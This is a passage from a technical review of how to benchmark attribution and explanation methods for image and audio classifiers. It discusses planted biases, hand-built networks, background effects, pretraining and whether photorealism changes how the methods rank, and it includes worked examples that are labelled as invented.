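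A cover that follows the object's outline reveals whether there is a handle, and even a rectangular cover may leave a shadow or reflection visible. Winter and colleagues describe how such traces can make an inpainting program replace an object with a similar one, because the most plausible filling for a tight mask is another object that would cast the same shadow. A test classifier could use the same traces, so the cover has to hide the object's shadow and reflection as well.

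The test should also use a version of the dataset without the planted bias. Otherwise, a classifier could infer the colour from any tint left uncovered, and then the class from the colour. A score near 50% suggests there is no leak, though a stronger classifier might still find one.

### When the model ignores the planted bias

Even with perfectly controlled images, a network may not learn the intended bias. In an extreme example from *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly and still did so when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. An attribution map that marked both objects would have matched the design of the dataset but misrepresented how the network classified the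 images.

A network's pretraining also affects how much it relies on an attribute. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) compared networks of the same design on chest X-rays with watermarks that matched the labels. When the watermarks contradicted the labels, the conventionally pretrained network had an AUC of 0.012, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A network pretrained on images and text relied on the watermarks significantly less.

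The most direct check is to change the attribute and measure the effect on the model's output, as Sixt and colleagues did with Two4Two. The images in each pair must differ only in that attribute, because any seam that changes along with it also contributes to the measured effect.

Another check is to train matched models, one with the bias and one without. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this with sounds in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. For each of five target sounds, they built one training set in which every target clip also contained a second sound, and another in which no clip did. The table shows how well the biased networks recognised the target on test clips with and without the second sound. The score averages the recall for the target and the recall for everything else.

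| Target and planted sound | With planted sound | Without it | Related concept found by the explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none |

The first four differences are statistically significant, but the clock made no measurable difference (P = 0.433). A small effect might have been missed because there were only 50 test clips per class.

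The last column comes from an explanation method that finds the important moments in each clip and summarises them in words. It produced no concept related to clocks. The test on the network suggests that there was no clock bias to find, although someone scoring the method against the dataset's design would count the missing concept as a failure.

The matched training sets also contained different recordings of the target sound, so differences between the networks might come from the recordings. With rendered images, the experimenter can reuse every scene and change only the colours. They should still train each version several times, because random starting weights can also make two networks differ.

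Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with geometric shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. About 95% of the attribution for a small convolutional network fell on the foreground shape when the background did not predict the class, compared with about half when it did.

For a vision transformer, the figure was only about 70% even with an uninformative background. Either the transformer used the background anyway or the maps were wrong, and finding out which requires an intervention on the background.

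### Networks with weights set by hand

The experimenter can remove this doubt by building a network by hand and choosing every weight. Zhang and colleagues built one that finds the dominant colour in a picture. To detect pixels with the colour $(R, G, B)$, it computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if the pixel's red value $r$ equals $R$ and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms work the same way for green and blue. If all three values match, the result is $3 - 2 = 1$. If only two match, it is 0. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel of a given target colour matters equally.

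Integrated gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the picture's true background colour, a very dark grey. The choice of baseline also mattered in CLEVR-XAI.

Another version of the model responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar images. On this version, the Insertion metric's ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.02 with their true ranking, compared with 0.42 on the original. This supports the objection that such metrics partly measure how a network reacts to unfamiliar images.

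The hand-built networks in *XAI-Units* process tables of numbers, and each has one simple behaviour, such as letting one feature cancel another. In one test, the attribution method DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a widely used software library that did not follow the recommendations of DeepLIFT's inventors. When they followed those recommendations, the error fell to zero. With a trained network, it would have been harder to tell whether the fault lay in the method, the software or the answer assumed to be correct.

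Hand-built networks can also make a method look worse than it is. For features that cancel each other, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, whereas their hand-built network concentrates it in a few units whose gradients become zero.

Their image datasets come without hand-built networks, and nobody knows how to set a network's weights by hand so that it recognises a mug in a photograph. For realistic images, the practical choice is therefore to intervene on a trained network, ideally with a matched model for comparison.

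### Attributes without a single importance value

Even with a perfect measurement, an attribute may not have one correct importance value. Suppose a network's logit for "mug" depends on the object's colour and on whether it has a handle:

| | No handle | Handle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 2 |
| Red | 1 | 6 |

The experimenter starts with a red object with a handle, paints it blue and then removes the handle. Colour accounts for 6 − 2 = 4 and the handle for 2 − 0 = 2. If they remove the handle first, the handle accounts for 6 − 1 = 5 and colour for 1 − 0 = 1. The effects add up to 6 in both orders, but the attribute they change first has the larger effect.

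Lee and colleagues had to make such choices for their ground truth. Each interacting pair consists of a number and a category. They remove the category first when it can cancel the number, and the number first when the category changes the number's weight. For rules such as "A and B", they divide the credit equally among the inputs that differ from a reference case.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a less arbitrary choice because it averages over every order. It gives colour (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the handle (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. But it requires rendering every combination of attribute values, which for nine attributes with two values each means $2^9 = 512$ renderings per scene. It also hides the interaction, because a network that always added 2.5 for red and 3.5 for a handle would have the same Shapley values.

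Realistic lighting makes attributes interact in ways that have nothing to do with the network. Under a red lamp, a white mug and a red mug look much alike, so repainting the mug has little effect on any classifier. The experimenter can report the effect of colour separately for each kind of light, or score explanations only on scenes where the attributes rank the same regardless of the order in which they are changed.

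### An illustration: mugs and bowls

A benchmark with rendered mugs and bowls in kitchen photographs could combine these checks. The design and all its numbers are an invented illustration.

The experimenter collects photographs of kitchens without mugs or bowls, records the light in each and inserts one object per picture. Position, size and angle vary at random. In the training set, 80% of the mugs are red and the rest blue, while 80% of the bowls are blue and the rest red. The test set uses different kitchens, and half the objects of each class are red. The experimenter also renders every training scene with colours that don't depend on the class, and trains a matched network on this unbiased version.

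To check whether the rest of the picture reveals the class, they cover each object and its footprint with a rectangle whose size doesn't depend on the class. A test classifier trained on the covered, unbiased pictures scores 51% on 1,000 new ones, which is consistent with guessing.

They then render 1,000 test scenes in both red and blue. The biased network's prediction flips in 80 of them, a flip rate $p$ of 8%. With $n = 1{,}000$ pairs, the 95% interval is

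$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.08 \pm 0.017,$$

or about 6.3% to 9.7%. In 1,000 placebo pairs from other scenes, new render noise flips only 20 predictions, or 2%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%. Colour therefore flips about 6 percentage points more predictions than noise does.

In 72 of the 80 cases where changing the colour flips the prediction, the biased network classifies the red version as a mug and the blue one as a bowl. Noise alone would produce about as many flips in each direction, so the effect matches the planted bias. In the matched network, changing the colour flips 2.3% of predictions, hardly more than noise. Replacing each mug with a bowl of the same colour, or the reverse, flips 85% of the biased network's predictions. The biased network therefore relies mainly on shape and less on colour.

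Next, the experimenter scores an attribution map for a picture of a red mug. The map puts 70% of its total attribution on the mug, 15% on the part of the counter that the mug tints, and 15% elsewhere. Its mass accuracy is 0.70 when measured against the mug's mask and 0.85 when measured against the footprint of colour, which also includes the tinted part of the counter.

Even the higher score doesn't show whether the map reveals the colour bias, because the mug's colour and shape share the same pixels, as in Two4Two. A network that used only colour could produce the same map as one that used only shape. Since the handle is also red, a bright patch there could reflect the use of either attribute.

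Comparing the maps of the biased and unbiased networks may not help either, because both networks rely mainly on shape and both maps could cover the whole mug. With attribution maps, the experimenter can test whether a method distinguishes the mug from the rest of the kitchen. But to test whether a method reveals the colour bias, they need explanations that separate the attributes, such as a counterfactual that turns the mug blue without changing its shape.

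## Does realism change the verdict on an explanation method?

One way to test whether realism matters is to rank explanation methods on pictures of coloured blocks, then rank them again on photorealistic renderings of the same scenes. If the order stayed the same, the extra realism would have been wasted effort. The evidence so far is mostly indirect. It suggests that a method's score depends on the structure of the background and on how the network was trained, but hardly any of it isolates the effect of photorealism.

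### The case for simple images

The main argument for simple images, which Sixt and colleagues made for Two4Two, is that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail on natural images with the same difficulties. If so, a cheap dataset can rule out bad methods before anyone pays for 3D models and rendering time. Yang and Kim similarly describe BAM as a pre-check to run before more expensive tests with people, not a replacement for them.

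Hesse and colleagues compare FunnyBirds to a controlled laboratory experiment, which gives clearer evidence because it excludes irrelevant influences. They concede that their birds don't fully represent natural images, but argue that the dataset is useful for as long as methods struggle with it. They also recommend a second set of tests on natural images.

FunnyBirds concludes that its findings seem to carry over to real data, since several of them match earlier results. For example, an earlier study with people also found that ProtoPNet's matches often make little sense. But one result contradicts earlier findings from tests that score single pixels. Replacing integrated gradients' scores with their absolute values lowered the average over the three FunnyBirds dimensions on every network: from 0.85 to 0.83 on VGG16, from 0.81 to 0.75 on ResNet-50 and from 0.82 to 0.76 on the vision transformer.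 The contradiction could come from the images or from scoring whole parts instead of pixels.

Passing a test proves little, because the test may have been easy. In CLEVR-XAI, integrated gradients assigned almost no relevance to the grey surface, but its baseline was also grey. The method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and on a grey surface that difference is close to zero whatever the network does. A kitchen has no single background colour, so a baseline of one colour wouldn't help the method as much.

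A method can also fail because of a quirk of the easy images. Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI largely because its maps are too coarse for tiny objects, and objects in photographs often fill much more of the picture. The easy-test argument therefore works only if the easy test contains no difficulty that the harder one lacks.

### FunnyBirds with real backgrounds

Hesse and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of realism directly when they tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts. They report that their analysis was "largely unaffected" and explain that the networks learned to ignore these "distractions". They give no figures for this trial, so the size of the change is unknown.

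The result may not apply to photographs of real birds, where the scenery often helps identify the species because ducks tend to be on water and woodpeckers on trees. In the trial, the backgrounds were random, so using them would not have helped a network identify the species. The networks already ignored them in the simple version, where removing a background object lowered the logit by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases for every network except one. The trial therefore suggests only that realistic scenery makes little difference when the network doesn't use it.

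The scores may also have hidden an effect of realism. Correctness and contrastivity compare the bird's parts only with one another. If a method spread half its attribution over the leaves behind the bird but still ranked the beak above the tail, neither score would change. The leaves could affect only the completeness score, which counts a part as important if that part receives more than a certain share of the total attribution. But the researchers choose the threshold that gives the best balance of scores, which could offset some of that effect.

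### Backgrounds that help the network

A background can affect explanations even when it is unrelated to the class. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) drew T and L shapes, each made of four blocks, onto grey images of 64 × 64 pixels. The backgrounds were white noise, in which every pixel varies independently; the same noise heavily blurred, so that neighbouring pixels have similar values; and ImageNet photographs. They combined these three backgrounds with four tasks to make 12 datasets of 40,000 images each.

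In the two simplest tasks, a T near one corner means one class and an L near the opposite corner means the other. The program adds the shape to the background in one task and multiplies the background by it in the other. In the third task, the shapes also move and rotate. In the fourth, every picture contains both shapes. In one class, both are lighter or both are darker than the background, and in the other class, one is lighter and one is darker.

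Clark and colleagues scored the maps of sixteen attribution methods in two ways. One is the same as rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. The other treats the map as a pile of sand and measures how far the sand must move to cover the shape evenly. If $\text{EMD}$ is the average distance and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between two pixels, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{\delta_{\max}}.$$

In a 64 × 64 picture, $\delta_{\max}$ is about 89 pixels, so a map whose attribution is 9 pixels from the correct location still scores about 0.9. A plain overlap score is stricter.

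In most cases, the methods did worse on blurred noise than on white noise. On blurred noise, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network beat nearly all of them in two of the tasks, the one with moving shapes and the one with two shapes. This result may make the methods look worse than they are, because the researchers blurred the noise much more than the shapes. The shapes therefore had the sharpest edges in the picture, which made them easy for an edge filter to find. In a photograph, the filter would also mark the edges of other things, such as fences and window frames.

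Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores to *suppressor variables*, which are inputs that say nothing about the class by themselves but help the network cancel out noise. Suppose a pixel inside the shape has the value $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is the shape's contribution and $n$ is the background's brightness. With blurred noise, a pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same background value, $x_2 = n$. The network can then compute

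$$x_1 - x_2 = s,$$

which removes the noise completely. With white noise, the neighbour's value is unrelated to $n$ and is of no use. Photographs resemble the blurred noise in this respect. As the researchers note, part of the background may show how bright the scene is, and a network can use it to correct for the light on the object.

Whether a map should mark $x_2$ depends on what counts as a correct explanation. Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically associated with the class or belongs to the shape by construction. Under this definition, marking $x_2$ is an error. But the network subtracts $x_2$, so raising it by 0.3 lowers the result by 0.3, and an intervention would show that the pixel matters. Some maps that score lower on blurred noise may therefore describe the network correctly. This problem rarely arises for a scene on a constant grey surface,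 because there is little noise to cancel.

Another weakness of the comparison between backgrounds is that the researchers chose a separate strength $\alpha$ for the shapes on each background, aiming for an accuracy of at least 80%. In three of the tasks, each picture is $\alpha$ times the rescaled shape plus $1-\alpha$ times the rescaled background. The table gives $\alpha$ and the accuracy of the convolutional network.

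| Task | White noise | Blurred noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, added | 0.03 / 90.1% | 0.02 / 99.9% | 0.10 / 93.9% |
| Fixed shape, multiplied | 0.64 / 100.0% | 0.04 / 98.5% | 0.30 / 91.3% |
| Moving shape | 0.575 / 100.0% | 0.375 / 100.0% | 0.60 / 99.9% |
| Two shapes | 0.10 / 100.0% | 0.10 / 100.0% | 0.20 / 100.0% |

White and blurred noise have the same strength only in the task with two shapes, and the photographs always have a different strength from the blurred noise. Where the strengths differ, a difference in explanation scores could come from either the background or the strength.

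The photographs also affected the networks differently. On photographs, the maps for a fully connected network tended to mark the background, while those for the convolutional network did well. An experimenter who tested only one of these networks could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how photographs affect explanations.

### Networks that have already seen photographs

Most image classifiers in practical use start from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Testing such a network on coloured blocks requires further training first, which may change the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to describe.

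Pretraining can affect explanations even after further training. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, drew artificial lesions onto real brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. Each picture is a slice through the brain with three to five bright spots, and the network has to decide whether the spots are round or irregular. The researchers define this by the *compactness* of a spot with area $A$ and perimeter $p$,

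$$\frac{4\pi A}{p^2},$$

which is 1 for a circle. Round lesions have a value above 0.8 and irregular ones a value below 0.4. A square, at 0.79, would just fail to count as round, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide, at 0.26, would count as irregular.

Oliveira and colleagues used two copies of the network VGG-16, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell male from female brains on scans without lesions. They then trained several versions of each on the lesions, changing only the first block of layers in one version, the first two blocks in the next, and so on up to the whole network. They measured how many of each map's highest-scoring pixels fell on a lesion.

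The network pretrained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately, but its explanations were often worse. When the researchers retrained only the first one or two blocks, every attribution method did worse on this network than on the one pretrained on scans. Deconvnet's maps for the photograph-pretrained network showed a regular grid over the whole brain. Because the researchers also found that more accurate networks tend to get better explanations, they compared networks of similar accuracy. In that comparison, every method gave better explanations for the networks pretrained on scans.

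They suggest that the other network still contains features for things such as cats and dogs, and that these features disturb methods that pass information backwards through the layers. If they are right, results for networks trained only on simple images may overstate how well these methods work on networks pretrained on photographs. But nobody measured which lesions each network used. All the lesions in a slice are of the same type, so a network could classify the slice from just one of them. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and a map perfectly marks the only one the network used, the map's score could be as low as 0.25. The original scan shows the brain without lesions, so researchers could easily erase them one at a time and measure the change in the logit.

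Even with this gap, the dataset has an advantage over scans labelled by doctors. Oliveira and colleagues point out that experts can overlook a pattern that a network has found, or mark something irrelevant because of an error in earlier research. A correct map would then look wrong. The artificial lesions avoid this problem and leave the rest of the brain unchanged, much as inserting a rendered car leaves the rest of the street unchanged.

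### Results from photographs

Pretrained networks are easiest to test on photographs, but the correct explanation for a photograph isn't known. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a hand-drawn mask of the object. One network, ResNet-50, was convolutional, and the other seven were transformers or convolutional-transformer hybrids.

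They measured location in two ways. In the *pointing game*, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside a rectangle around the object. These rectangles cover 59% of the picture on average, so a random pixel usually falls inside one. The second, stricter measure is the share of a map's total score that falls on the object itself. A random map would get 0.18. The table shows both measures for two explanation methods.

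| Network | Pointing game, Grad-CAM | Pointing game, VarGrad | Share on object, Grad-CAM | Share on object, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM got a perfect score in the pointing game on Swin-B, though almost half of its attribution fell outside the object. On EfficientViT-B2, it did badly on both measures.

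The share on the object is the same quantity as CLEVR-XAI's mass accuracy, so the two sets of results are comparable for the five methods they have in common. The photograph scores in this table are for ResNet-50.

| Method | CLEVR-XAI | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.58 |

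Grad-CAM ranks last on CLEVR-XAI but joint first on the photographs. Someone who used CLEVR-XAI as an easy test and dropped the worst method would therefore have dropped one of the two best on the photographs. This is some evidence against relying on an easy test, but the tests also differ in ways other than realism. The objects in the photographs are larger, the network is different, and the two groups of researchers processed the maps differently.

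Grad-CAM marks the background on EfficientViT-B2, and the masks can't show whether the map is wrong or the network uses the background. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the map is wrong, because every location in this network's last layer mixes information from the whole picture and so no longer corresponds to one part of the scene. They found that activity in that layer is spread much more evenly than in Swin-B. This explanation is plausible, especially since VarGrad put more than twice as much of its score on the object as Grad-CAM did in the same network. Cleanly removing the object or the background would test it more directly, but that isn't possible with a photograph.

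A test based on disturbing the pixels was also inconclusive. The researchers changed random sets of 224 pixels and checked whether the output changed more when the attribution in the set was higher. The average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every combination of method and network, and the methods did not differ significantly (P = 0.57). The researchers caution that other settings might give a clearer result.

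They found that the ranking of the methods depends heavily on the network, which is their most useful finding for a study of realism. All eight networks saw the same photographs, yet the average Spearman correlation between two networks' pointing-game rankings was only 0.35. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so network design may not account for all of the disagreement. Any comparison of simple and realistic images that also changes the network will therefore find different rankings, whether or not realism matters.

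### What predictions can and can't tell

More is known about how realism affects predictions. Networks that estimate which way a car is facing make smaller errors on photographs if they were trained on renderings with complex materials and varied, directional light instead of plain materials and even light. But Abu Alhaija and colleagues found that correct lighting hardly helped a network to outline cars. The value of a particular kind of realism seems to depend on the task.

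Nor is a fairly realistic rendering always enough for a network trained on photographs, as the low accuracies on *PUG: ImageNet* showed.

None of this shows how realism affects explanations. A network could classify plain and realistic cars equally well but use the outline for the plain cars and the reflections on the paint for the realistic ones. An attribution method might find outlines easily but miss reflections, so it would score lower on the realistic cars even though the network's accuracy was the same.

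### Ranking methods at several levels of realism

A direct test would render one set of scene descriptions in several styles and rank the explanation methods in each style. The objects, positions, masks and planted biases would stay the same, while the materials, lighting and accuracy of the renderer would change. None of the benchmarks discussed above does this.

A cartoon kitchen can be as crowded as a real one, so the experimenter would have to vary clutter separately from photorealism. Each scene would need four versions: tidy and cluttered, each with plain and photorealistic rendering. If the ranking of explanation methods changed only with clutter, researchers could add more objects to their plainly rendered datasets instead of improving the rendering.

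The choice of network is harder. If the experimenter trains a new network on each version, a change in the ranking may come from differences between the networks. If they train one network on the plain version and test it on all four, it may fail on the realistic ones because it wasn't trained on images like them. A reasonable compromise would be to train one network on a mixture of all four. The experimenter would still have to repeat the interventions in each version, because the network might rely on a mug's handle in the plain pictures and on its glaze in the realistic ones.

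To compare two rankings, the experimenter can use *Kendall's rank correlation*. It looks at every pair of methods and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree and there are $n$ methods,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The scores in this table are invented to show the calculation.

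| Method | Plain | Photorealistic |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Five methods make ten pairs. A and B swap places, and so do C and D, but the other eight pairs keep their order, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Most scores are lower on the photorealistic images, but this affects the choice of method only if the order also changes.

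With only five methods, a $\tau$ of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 14 give a $\tau$ of at least 0.6, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about 12% of the time. With ten methods, they would do so less than 1% of the time. The real scores for CLEVR-XAI and the photographs give a $\tau$ of 0, since four pairs agree, four disagree and two are tied on the photographs.

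The experimenter also needs to know how much the ranking changes when the images stay the same. The published scores for FunnyBirds allow a rough estimate. Five general-purpose methods have a correctness score, counting integrated gradients with and without absolute values as two. For these five, $\tau$ is 0.6 between VGG16 and the vision transformer, 0.4 between ResNet-50 and the transformer, and 0 between VGG16 and ResNet-50. The value of 0 partly reflects noise, because all five scores on ResNet-50 lie between 0.53 and 0.59, and retraining that network changed the integrated gradients score by 0.02.

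Researchers studying realism would therefore first have to train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their rankings within each version of the images. If the rankings from two networks have a $\tau$ of 0.6 on the same plain images, a $\tau$ of 0.6 between plain and photorealistic images is no sign that realism matters. If the two networks' rankings have a $\tau$ of 0.95 instead, a $\tau$ of 0.6 between plain and photorealistic images would mean that the choice of images had changed the verdict.
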